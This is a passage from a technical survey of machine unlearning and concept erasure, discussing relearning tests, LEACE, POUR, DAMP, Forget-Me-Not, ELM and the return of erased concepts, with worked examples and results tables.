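The usual test trains the network on a few pictures of the forgotten class and counts the steps until it recognises the class again. Quick relearning suggests that the network hadn't really forgotten. Golatkar and colleagues included relearning time among the readouts an attacker might use, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines gradient ascent with noise in an unlearning method that aims for a long delay.

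Even a network that has never seen an airplane can learn the class quickly, because it already has features for wings, sky and metal from other classes. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of a trace only if it is faster than in a model retrained without the class and then given the same pictures and training. Siddiqui and colleagues included this control, as did Dolgova and colleagues when they trained new heads on half of the deleted images. Jain and colleagues used story models that had never trained on twists as the same kind of control.

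*Erased, but Not Gone* used ten retrained models as the control. Each network trained on five airplane pictures until it recognised at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set. The table also gives the linear probe's accuracy on airplanes before this training. The POUR-D method works directly on the features.

| Network | Probe accuracy (%) | Runs reaching 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then (%) |
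|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.14 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71 |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| SSD | 70.24 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63 |
| POUR-D | 70.24 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | 0 of 3 | never | – |

SCRUB's network relearned the class about ten times as fast as the retrained models, but by then it got every picture from the other nine classes wrong. A network that trains only on airplanes can reach 90% accuracy on them by answering "airplane" to everything. SCRUB's seems to have done so, which means its speed is not clear evidence that it failed to forget the class. The retrained models had also begun to answer "airplane" for pictures from other classes, though not for all of them.

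SSD and POUR-D provide much better evidence of a trace. They recovered sooner than any of the retrained models and still got about four in five of the other pictures right. Each was run only three times, and one POUR-D run failed.

Amnesiac's result shows that slow relearning isn't evidence of forgetting. Its network never got back to 90%, yet a probe could recognise airplanes better from its features than from those of any other network in the table. The time it takes to relearn a class depends on how far its score has to rise as well as on the features. Lowering the airplane bias by 150 instead of 15 leaves the features the same, but the head needs many more steps to make up the difference. A company could therefore pass a relearning test by suppressing the class more strongly. Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure for the related reason that accuracy on a forgotten class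 is so easy to restore.

### Relearning without a single picture

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tested whether an attacker could restore a class without any images or a copy of the original network. The attacker has the unlearned network's weights and knows which class is missing.

The attacker draws random feature vectors from a normal distribution and passes them through the head. For each retained class, the attacker collects many vectors that the head assigns to it, keeps the label on those with the highest confidence, and relabels those with the lowest confidence as "airplane". The attacker then trains only the head on both groups.

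It may seem strange that relabelled noise can teach a network about airplanes. The low-confidence vectors lie near the boundaries between the remaining classes, and Dehghani and colleagues found that images of a forgotten class also tend to get low-confidence answers. The noise doesn't have to look like airplanes in any detail. Let μ_S be the mean of the relabelled vectors and μ_E the mean feature vector of real airplanes. Their Proposition 1 says that one training step on the relabelled vectors raises the average airplane's score for "airplane", relative to its score for another class j, if

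μ_S · μ_E + r_j > 0

where r_j is a correction for an approximation in the derivation. If μ_S is (1, 1) and μ_E is (3, −1), the dot product is 2. The step moves the airplane row towards (1, 1), which raises the scores of real airplanes even though the two means point in quite different directions. The proposition covers only a single step and only the relabelled vectors, so it shows how the attack can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

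Dehghani and colleagues guard against the problem that SCRUB's network had, of answering "airplane" to everything, by combining two quantities. R_f is the rise in forget accuracy, and R_r is 1 minus any fall in retain accuracy, with all accuracies between 0 and 1. The relearning score is their harmonic mean:

RS = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f)

For networks retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the attack's new head raised average accuracy on the missing class from 0% to 32.72% and lowered retain accuracy from 95.19% to 92.42%. The networks had never trained on that class, and the attacker had no images of it. These averages give an R_f of 0.327, an R_r of 0.972 and a score of about 0.49.

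To allow for this, Dehghani and colleagues subtract the score of a network retrained without the same class and call the difference ΔRS. They warn that a high score with a ΔRS near zero isn't evidence of a trace. Their main results give the highest ΔRS among the ten classes they tested on each dataset, and by that measure all ten unlearning methods do worse than retraining on all three datasets. The averages give a different impression. The following table shows how much the attack raised average forget accuracy, in points above or below the rise in the retrained networks:

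| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | −0.7 | −13.3 | −1.6 |
| NegGrad+ | −9.7 | +22.4 | −10.0 |
| SCRUB | +0.5 | +27.3 | −3.6 |
| Random labelling | +26.0 | +32.5 | +9.4 |
| SalUn | +39.8 | −11.0 | −16.6 |
| DELETE | +62.5 | +14.7 | −5.8 |
| Bad Teacher | +62.4 | +50.4 | +1.4 |

DELETE and Bad Teacher, two more methods that train the class away, left CIFAR-10 classes almost entirely recoverable. After DELETE, forget accuracy rose from 0% to 95.19%, nearly three times the figure for the retrained networks, which is strong evidence that something remained from the original training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the class came back less on average after eight of the ten methods than after retraining. SalUn's highest ΔRS there was +0.14, although its average rise was 16.6 points below the control's. The averages are a better guide because each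 of these classes has only 50 test images, and the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive.

An average below the control doesn't prove that a class is gone, because another attack may succeed where this one fails. Dehghani and colleagues also ran an earlier attack that builds a new row for the head from five real pictures of the class. On Tiny-ImageNet, it recovered an average of 37.00% to 86.20% of the class after each of the ten methods, but only 4.20% in the retrained networks. By this measure, all ten methods seem to have left a large trace of the class.

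The control's score of 4.20% is suspiciously low. In Gao and colleagues' retrained networks, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class mean recognised 71.20% of a missing Tiny-ImageNet class. They used a larger ResNet and many more pictures to compute the means, but retrained networks evidently can separate a class they have never seen. The five-picture attack probably scores so low because the row it builds doesn't suit the retrained networks' heads. If so, part of the excess comes from the attack rather than from anything the unlearned networks retained. A retrained control is therefore most informative when the attack is known to work on it.

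An operator who publishes a network's weights but doesn't want anyone to restore the class still has to consider the accuracy before any subtraction. In the retrained networks, the attack that uses no pictures restored up to 54.10% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class and 80.00% on one CIFAR-100 class.

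## Removing a class from the representation

Anyone can replace the head of a network whose weights are published, so an operator who publishes them must remove a class from the feature vectors to keep it forgotten. An exact condition determines when a linear probe on those vectors can do no better than guessing, and a formula changes the vectors to meet that condition.

### When no linear predictor can find the concept

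Both come from *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues. They designed the method (short for "least-squares concept erasure") to remove attributes such as gender or race from a network's features, but the mathematics also applies to a class such as "airplane".

Let x be a picture's feature vector, and let z be 1 if the picture shows an airplane and 0 if it doesn't. A linear predictor of z computes a score w · x + b. The simplest alternative ignores the picture and always gives the same score. The theorem states that no linear predictor beats the best constant score exactly when

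E[x | z = 1] = E[x | z = 0]

where E is the average. In words, airplanes must have the same average feature vector as everything else. This is the same as saying that every entry of x has zero covariance with z. Researchers call such a concept linearly guarded. Beating the constant means having a lower average loss, and the theorem covers all convex losses, including the cross-entropy loss that researchers usually use to train probes.

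If airplanes and other pictures have the same average feature vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average convex loss than the best constant score. A linear predictor's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so both groups have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, giving every picture that score can't raise the average loss. If the average vectors differ, a predictor can improve on the best constant by adding a small weight along the difference between them.

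LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the feature vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the features so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. P then keeps only the component along the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes that component.

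Suppose two airplanes have the feature vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two other pictures have (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both entries already have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the rescaling changes nothing. The groups differ only in the first entry, which averages 1 over all four pictures, and the formula sets it to 1 for each picture. Each airplane now has the same features as one of the other pictures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE never removes more than one direction of the rescaled features for a yes-or-no concept. Of all the formulas that guard the concept by multiplying x by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE also changes the features least.

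A nonlinear predictor may still find a linearly guarded concept. Suppose the feature vector is a single number, which is 1 or 2 for airplanes and 0, 1 or 2 for other pictures. The average is 1.5 for airplanes and 1 for the others. Subtracting 0.5 from only the airplanes' numbers makes the averages equal, but the airplanes now have 0.5 or 1.5, which no other picture has. Before the change, a 1 or a 2 could have come from either group. EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, warns of this effect in a version of the method that uses each picture's true label. The standard version applies the same formula to every picture, so it can't add information about the concept, but it may leave nonlinear information in place.

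### Projecting out the forgotten class

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, use a similar projection to forget a class. They justify it with neural collapse, the pattern in which the class means are equally far apart and each row of the head points towards its own class mean. If w is the row for the forgotten class, their method POUR-P multiplies every feature vector by

P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖²

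where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The multiplication removes the component along w and keeps everything else. Their Proposition 3.2 shows that if C classes form the collapsed pattern, the remaining C − 1 classes form a smaller version of it after the projection. They are still equally far apart, so the network can still tell them apart.

The three-class example of neural collapse shows what happens when the forgotten class is "airplane":

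| Class | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bird | (−1/2, √3/2) | (0, √3/2) |
| Ship | (−1/2, −√3/2) | (0, −√3/2) |

According to the proof, the remaining means should each have a squared length of C(C − 2)/(C − 1)², which is 3/4, and the cosine of the angle between them should be −1/(C − 2), which is −1. The values in the table match these predictions. Birds and ships are now at opposite points, and airplanes lie midway between them.

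Forget accuracy falls to zero because the old head now gives every picture an airplane score of 0. The bird and ship scores are always opposite numbers, so one of them is higher than the airplane score unless the picture lies exactly at the midpoint.

The average of the bird and ship means is also (0, 0). If there are equally many birds and ships, "airplane or not" therefore meets the condition in LEACE's theorem, and a linear yes-or-no probe can do no better than to give its features a weight of zero. But a three-way linear classifier can recognise every airplane. Write h for the second entry of the feature vector and use these scores:

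bird = 2h, ship = −2h, airplane = 1

A bird has an h of about 0.87, so it scores 1.73 for "bird", −1.73 for "ship" and 1 for "airplane". A ship scores 1.73 for "ship". An airplane scores 0 for "bird", 0 for "ship" and 1 for "airplane". The "airplane" score is only a bias, so this classifier recognises an airplane because it looks like neither a bird nor a ship. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) warns generally that a model may infer a linearly guarded concept indirectly from other information in the features.

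Even the yes-or-no result holds only for the loss, and a linear rule can still beat guessing on accuracy. Suppose a test set has 50 airplanes, 25 birds and 25 ships. The linear rule "airplane if h is below 0.4" gets all the airplanes and birds right and all the ships wrong, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a probe on a convex loss won't produce this rule, because training minimises the loss rather than the number of errors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random airplane above a random picture of something else.

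A definition of concept-level forgetting must therefore specify the probe. Yu and colleagues used a yes-or-no probe, while Gao and colleagues used one that chooses among all the classes. In a perfectly collapsed network after POUR-P, the yes-or-no probe would detect no airplanes, but the all-class probe would recognise every one. To defeat both probes, a method would have to scatter the airplanes' representations among those of the birds and ships.

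### What POUR compares itself with

Le and colleagues define forgetting by the distribution of feature vectors rather than by a probe. Their definition, "representation-level weak unlearning", requires this distribution to be close to that of a retrained model. They prove that POUR-P is optimal in this sense if the network has fully collapsed and each class's features scatter equally in all directions.

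The proof works for the retained classes, whose means match the retrained model's after a rotation and rescaling, but it is less convincing for the forgotten class. The main bound weights that class's mismatch by how often the network predicts the class, so the mismatch drops out of the bound once the network stops predicting "airplane". But airplane pictures still produce feature vectors, and there is no particular reason to expect a retrained model to map them to zero. It might instead map most of them near the feature vectors for birds.

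POUR-P also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so anyone with the weights can skip the projection. A second version, POUR-D, trains those layers to produce the projected features themselves. It uses only the forget set and minimises

‖φ_new(x) − Pφ_old(x)‖²

for each forgotten picture x.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes was 94.97% after POUR-P and 92.86% after POUR-D, compared with 94.47% for the original network and 94.68% for a retrained one. On the forgotten class, the CKA similarity between POUR-D's features and the retrained model's was 0.31, barely above the original network's 0.26. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set produced a similarity of 0.63 to the retrained model.

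Le and colleagues tested the features with a linear membership attack, whose success rate fell from 56.70% to 51.80% after POUR-D. This attack doesn't measure whether the class can still be recognised from the features. *Erased, but Not Gone* measured this with a probe, which recognised 70.24% of airplanes after POUR-D, compared with 45.14% after retraining. On this evidence, POUR-D meets neither the concept-level definition nor its own.

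### A head that follows the features

Many unlearning methods reach zero forget accuracy by turning the head away from the features. Gao and colleagues prevent this by calculating the head from the features. Before each pass through the data, they average each class's feature vectors, subtract the overall average, scale the result to length 1, and use it as the head's row for that class. The head then stays fixed while an ordinary unlearning method trains the other layers. Since the airplane row points toward the airplane features, the method has to move those features to lower the airplane score.

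They call this a class-mean-features (CMF) classifier and combined it with five existing methods. These are the results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, all in per cent:

| Method | Probe on forgotten class, ordinary head | Probe on forgotten class, CMF | Forget accuracy, CMF | Retain accuracy, CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 |
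| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 |

UNSIR, which trains the network on noise labelled as the forgotten class, improved by far the most. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised 31.16% of the forgotten class, compared with 77.35% after retraining, and retain accuracy was about two points below the original network's 93.98%. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 35.20%, compared with 85.20% after retraining, and retain accuracy fell from 74.61% to 72.72%. UNSIR comes much closer to concept-level forgetting than POUR-D does, but the probe still beats chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

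Gao and colleagues' methods scored below retraining on the probe for single CIFAR-100 classes, but random labelling and SalUn stayed above the retrained score on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues write that their methods "consistently" score below retraining, which is not true of the CIFAR-10 results.

The networks also no longer meet the output-level definition. After random labelling with the new head, the network still classified four in five pictures of the forgotten class correctly. An operator can fix this afterwards by editing the bias, so it shouldn't count against a method that removes the class from the features.

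### Limiting information about the forgotten pictures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave the network as it is and add a small transformation f between the feature vector and the head. Their definition of forgetting is

I(Z′; X_f) = 0

where X_f is a picture from the forget set, Z′ is its feature vector after the transformation, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Since they can't compute this directly, they train f on a loss with two parts:

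average of ‖z − f(z)‖² over retained pictures + β × average of ‖z_j − f(z_i)‖² over pairs

In each pair, z_i belongs to a forgotten picture and z_j to any training picture. The retained part keeps the other classes where they are. The forgetting part is lowest when f sends every forgotten picture to the average of all the feature vectors, so it pulls the airplanes towards the middle, much as POUR does.

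If f sent all the airplanes to exactly that point, the feature vector would contain no information about which airplane picture the network had received, so the mutual information would be zero, as the definition requires. But the vector would still identify the picture as an airplane, because f would send no other class to that point. The definition therefore suits the photographer's request better than the operator's.

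In the main version, f is a linear map, so a linear probe can still use a direction unless f removes it completely. If f shrinks the direction to a hundredth of its size, a new head can restore it by multiplying it by a hundred.

On CIFAR-10, the method gave 93.5% retain accuracy and 1.9% forget accuracy, compared with 94.1% and 0.0% for retraining. With five CIFAR-100 classes to forget, retain accuracy was 73.4%, down from 73.8%, and forget accuracy was 0.2%. Almudévar and Ortega don't report a linear probe for the forgotten classes. They acknowledge that the original feature vectors still encode the forget set, and offer the method only for networks whose weights users can't see. To protect published weights, they suggest training the earlier layers on the same loss, which would take more computation.

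### Editing several layers

A class can be easy to recognise in an earlier layer even if the last feature vector hides it. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, therefore edit the network at five depths. At each one, their method DAMP averages the features of every class. It then subtracts from the forgotten class's average whatever a weighted sum of the retained averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction q, and DAMP changes the weights W of the next layer to

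W′ = W(I − αqqᵀ)

This makes the next layer less sensitive to q. The strength of the edit is

α = (2a − 1) × ℓ/5

where ℓ is the depth, from 1 to 5, and a is the accuracy of a probe that separates the forgotten class from the others there. If a is 0.8 at depth 2, α is 0.24. If a is 0.95 at depth 5, α is 0.9. The early layers change least because the classes share most of their features there.

In the earlier example with features for wings, sky and metal, a bird has (1, 1, 0), a truck has (0, 0, 1) and an airplane has (1, 1, 1), which is the sum of the other two. Nothing remains after the subtraction, so DAMP makes no edit. If airplanes also had a propeller feature that no retained class shared, DAMP would reduce the network's response to propellers and preserve the three features that birds and trucks use. A new head could still recognise airplanes by their combination of wings, sky and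 metal. This fits DAMP's aim of resembling a network that never trained on the class.

DAMP reduced forget accuracy to zero in every single-class test. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was 86.20%, compared with 85.96% after retraining. For a five-layer network, the figures were 90.33% and 90.70%. The last of the five edits changes the head, so zero forget accuracy alone is weak evidence that the class was removed from the features.

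Hatami and colleagues check the features with a score they call selectivity:

selectivity = fall in AUROC for the forgotten class − fall in accuracy on the retained classes

Probes measure both falls relative to the original network. In the chart for forgetting cats and dogs, DAMP is closer to the retrained network than the other methods are. But the selectivity score combines two results and measures only the change, so a network could score well even if a probe still recognised the forgotten classes well.

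The formula for α is supposed to leave nothing to tune, but α was sometimes increased by hand. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, 3 was added to every value of α. With an α of 3.5, the edit multiplies the component along the class direction q by 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, which reverses the component and makes it larger. This can stop the old head from predicting the class, but it doesn't remove the direction.

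### The cost to other classes and tasks

Stronger erasure can damage the classes the network should keep. When DAMP removed ten Tiny-ImageNet classes from the five-layer network, retain accuracy fell from 54.78% to 34.68%, though ResNet-18 lost only about one percentage point. When Almudévar and Ortega raised β, their method's weight on forgetting, from 0.001 to 0.1, retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 30.7% with a linear transformation and to 1.0% with a deeper one.

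Neural collapse makes erasure look less harmful than it is, because it puts all classes equally far apart, so removing one affects no neighbour more than any other. Le and colleagues also tested POUR on a network that labels each pixel of a photograph, and scored how well its regions overlapped the correct ones. Removing "dog" lowered this score for the remaining categories from 77.81 to 71.53, while removing "bicycle" lowered it only from 78.96 to 77.58. Dogs probably share more features with the remaining categories, such as cats, than bicycles do. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) proves that, for a method used on image generators, changing the target concept forces at least a proportional change in a related concept.

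The erased features may also be useful for a task that nobody has tested yet. Dolgova and colleagues found that random labelling lowered accuracy on flowers by nearly 15 points, while retraining did not lower it. A method that erases more than retraining does might remove the wing features that an insect classifier would later use.

Erasure can work well when the concept varies within the task's classes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from the features of short biographies. Three kinds of nonlinear probe then predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common one, while probes still identified the person's profession 73.3% to 75.4% of the time. Most professions include both men and women, so a method can mix their features within each profession. But no picture in CIFAR-10 is labeled both "airplane" and "bird", so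 hiding the airplanes means giving them the features of some other class. Even for attributes like gender, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, and each lost dimension may carry useful information.

### A gap where the class used to be

Erasing a class can also reveal which class is missing. Le and colleagues call forgetting of airplanes complete when the network, shown an airplane, gives every remaining class the same probability. If it still assigns high probability to the correct class for birds and ships, anyone who shows it a few pictures of each can guess that airplanes were erased. The attack by Dehghani and colleagues, which restored classes without any pictures, relied on the same tendency towards low confidence.

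With POUR-P, an attacker could even use the gap to restore the class. The projection P maps only the direction w to zero, so if someone publishes P as a separate layer, the attacker can calculate w from it, up to sign and length. The earlier layers are unchanged, so attaching w to them as a new row would make the network recognise airplanes again without using any airplane pictures.

Scattering the airplanes among the other classes would close the gap, but the network would then classify many of them as birds or ships with full confidence. For some operators, a confident error is worse than an uncertain answer. A medical classifier that has forgotten a disease should preferably be unsure about patients who have it, even if the uncertainty reveals which disease was removed.

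Gao and colleagues accept a small loss of retain accuracy in exchange for less transferable features, and leave the exact trade-off to future work. Almudévar and Ortega would rather a method lose accuracy than fail to forget. They tested a version that uses the rows of the head in place of retained pictures. When they added noise to those rows, retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 71.5%, but forget accuracy stayed below 7%. *MANCE* (2026) adds a step to existing erasure methods to keep the edited features within the range that natural inputs produce. This step is meant to protect other information, but it might also make a gap less obvious.

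Hatami and colleagues propose that an unlearned network should treat the forgotten class much like a class it has never seen, although some low-level features of the forgotten class may remain. They compared forgotten frogs with trucks, which the network had not trained on, in a two-dimensional plot of the features. Training the same probe on both classes would be a stronger test. If the probe recognised frogs more easily than trucks, something could remain from the original training, or the erasure could have made frogs stand out. Repeating the comparison in a network retrained without frogs would help to show which.

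## Removing concepts from text and image generators

A classifier that has forgotten frogs must still give every picture of a frog one of its remaining labels. Text and image generators have no list of class labels to choose from. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an image generator produces a grid of pixels. A language model's head has a row for each token, but deleting the row for "frog" wouldn't stop the model from describing a small green animal that hops and croaks.

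Bogen and colleagues argue that generators have changed what people mean by unlearning. After a classifier unlearns something, its answer for a picture may change from "cat" to "dog", but the set of possible answers stays the same. With a generator, people also want to control what the model can produce, so "unlearning" now covers both removing the effect of training data from the model and suppressing unwanted content in its outputs.

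### Observed and latent information

Removal and suppression deal with different kinds of information. Observed information is contained in particular training items, such as a photograph or a phone number. Latent information is a pattern the model has learned across many items, such as what Spiderman looks like. A developer can remove observed information by finding the items that contain it and retraining without them. Suppression mostly targets latent information, since it limits what the model produces regardless of where the model learned it.

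Neither can replace the other. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still produce someone's number after it has been deleted from the training data. Similarly, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain, and the new model might still draw a character that a court would find "substantially similar". Deleting everything connected with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might prevent this, but the model would also lose much that nobody objected to.

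Bogen and colleagues give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World. Those photographs show Mickey, so the example demonstrates how hard it is to find every picture of a character, not that a model can draw a character absent from its training data.

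A developer can suppress outputs by training or editing the model further, or by putting a filter around it. A filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so the whole system still contains the information even if the model has lost it. The filter may also block parodies that copyright law allows. If a company publishes its model's weights, users can run the model without any filter.

The difference between deleting data and suppressing outputs also matters in law. If a company trained on someone's data without consent, suppressing the outputs doesn't address the complaint. But in 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to suppress certain search results without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Suppression is also the better remedy when a model can guess someone's health from the records of similar people who agreed to share theirs, because deleting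 that person's own records wouldn't prevent the guess.

Researchers don't agree on which methods count as removal. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify methods by their intended effect. They count gradient ascent as removal, because it is meant to reverse the training, and teaching a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression. Bogen and colleagues count most further training of either kind as suppression, because it doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone. Ren and colleagues also discuss evidence that many methods intended for removal work more like suppression.

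Suppression is close to output-level forgetting, and removal is close to instance-level forgetting. Neither corresponds to concept-level forgetting.

### Separating a name from a picture

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early definition of concept removal for image generators, based on the link between words and pictures. It defines concept forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents". After forgetting, the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" should no longer produce his face.

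Their method changes how the generator uses the prompt. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. At each step, layers called cross-attention layers let the prompt guide the result. Each position in the unfinished picture gives every token in the prompt a weight a, and the weights add up to 1. The position then receives a weighted average of vectors v, one for each token:

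h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Forget-Me-Not trains the network to reduce the sum of the squared attention weights on the forgotten name. Suppose a position where the face would appear gives "Musk" a weight of 0.6, which adds 0.36 to the sum. If training lowers the weight to 0.1, it adds 0.01. The other tokens then have 90% of the weight at that position, so the name has little effect on what appears there. Training requires a few reference pictures and as few as 35 steps, which take about 30 seconds.

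Zhang and colleagues compare this with banning a word. Removing the tokens for "Hillary Clinton" could also stop the model from drawing Bill Clinton. They add that banning a word leaves the concept in the model, because someone can search for a new input vector that produces the same face.

Zhang and colleagues' own definition has a similar weakness. A generator could satisfy it while still containing everything it needs to draw Musk's face, as long as the prompt no longer produces that face. They chose the definition because it lets the model keep as much of its drawing ability as possible. Satisfying it is therefore closer to changing a classifier's final layer so that it stops using certain features than to erasing those features.

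A more recent method removes part of the network instead. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, compare how strongly each connection responds to a prompt with the concept, such as "a golf ball on the table", and one without it, such as "a table". A connection's score for the concept is

S = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

where μ_c is its average response with the concept, μ_b its average response without it, and σ_b the standard deviation of the responses without it. Averages of 5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 give a score of 2. The method then sets the connections that score consistently high to zero.

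When Deng and colleagues did this for several concepts at once, they found that a small group of connections responded to most or all of the concepts. Removing these connections badly damaged the pictures, so the method keeps any connection that responds to more than a chosen share of the concepts. It removes fewer than 0.3% of the connections. As with dinosaurs and wolves, a generator uses some of the same features for many concepts, so keeping those connections may leave part of each forgotten concept behind.

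### Using the model's own judgement

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different definition for language models, in which a model has forgotten a concept if it writes fluent text that the original model would not classify as showing knowledge of that concept. The paper's method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), turns this classification into a training target.

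The original model reads the same text after two different introductions. One describes the writer as an expert on the subject and the other as a novice. ELM then changes the probability of each next token x:

P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

P(x) is the original probability, η sets the strength of the change, and ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the fraction also measures how much more likely a novice is than an expert to have written the text, according to the model.

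Suppose the subject is Harry Potter and the text so far is "Harry's owl is called". To keep the arithmetic short, allow only two possible next words:

| Next word | Original | After "expert" | After "novice" | Original × novice / expert | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Oliver | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.84 |

With η = 1, the probability of the right answer falls from 80% to 16%. ELM trains the model to match these new probabilities on texts about the subject and its old probabilities on other texts. Smaller models trained only this way start to write nonsense when asked about the subject, so ELM also trains them on passages generated from the new probabilities.

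ELM makes these changes through low-rank updates. It leaves each original table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables. A 4,096-by-4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, but a 4,096-by-4 table and a 4-by-4,096 table together have only 32,768. Gandikota and colleagues add the updates to the early layers, where they found they could change knowledge most precisely. A company that publishes its model would have to merge the updates into the weights, since anyone who received the updates as a separate file could leave them out.

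The main test uses WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge. The last column measures how improbable the first model's text about the forgotten subject is under a second language model, so a lower number means more fluent text.

| Model and method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Surprise |
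|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |

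RMU, an earlier method, pushes the model's internal activations towards random vectors when the input is about the subject. On Zephyr-7B it removed about as much knowledge as ELM, but the model's text was much less fluent. On Llama3-8B-Instruct the text was more fluent than with ELM, but RMU left far more of the biology knowledge in the model.

The expert and novice introductions matter, at least for biology. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random values, Zephyr-7B still got 57.9% of the biology questions right. Its cybersecurity score fell to 28.7%, so almost any disturbance may be enough to lower it. ELM also lowered Llama-2-7B Chat's score on Harry Potter questions from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above chance.

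It is hard to know what a model should score on a test of knowledge it lacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that had never read about the subject could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing just by being good at tests, and a score close to 25% doesn't prove that a model resembles one that has never read about it.

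Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Zephyr-7B to pick out the right answers. After ELM, the probes did little better than chance, which is stronger evidence of forgetting than the output-level definition requires. But the early layers produced unusually large or small activations for the forgotten subjects, which could reveal what had been erased.

ELM's target is still defined by behaviour. It comes from a model trained on the subject and prompted to write like someone who doesn't know it, and the method doesn't require the result to match a model trained without the texts. Gandikota and colleagues also report some loss of knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and they tested only English.

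### Concepts that return

Erased concepts can come back when someone trains a generator on other things. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, used seven methods to make Stable Diffusion forget 100 celebrities, and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test, they made it forget automobiles, ships and birds and trained it on other objects. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the forgotten person or object:

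| Method | Celebrities, before (%) | Celebrities, after (%) | Objects, before (%) | Objects, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

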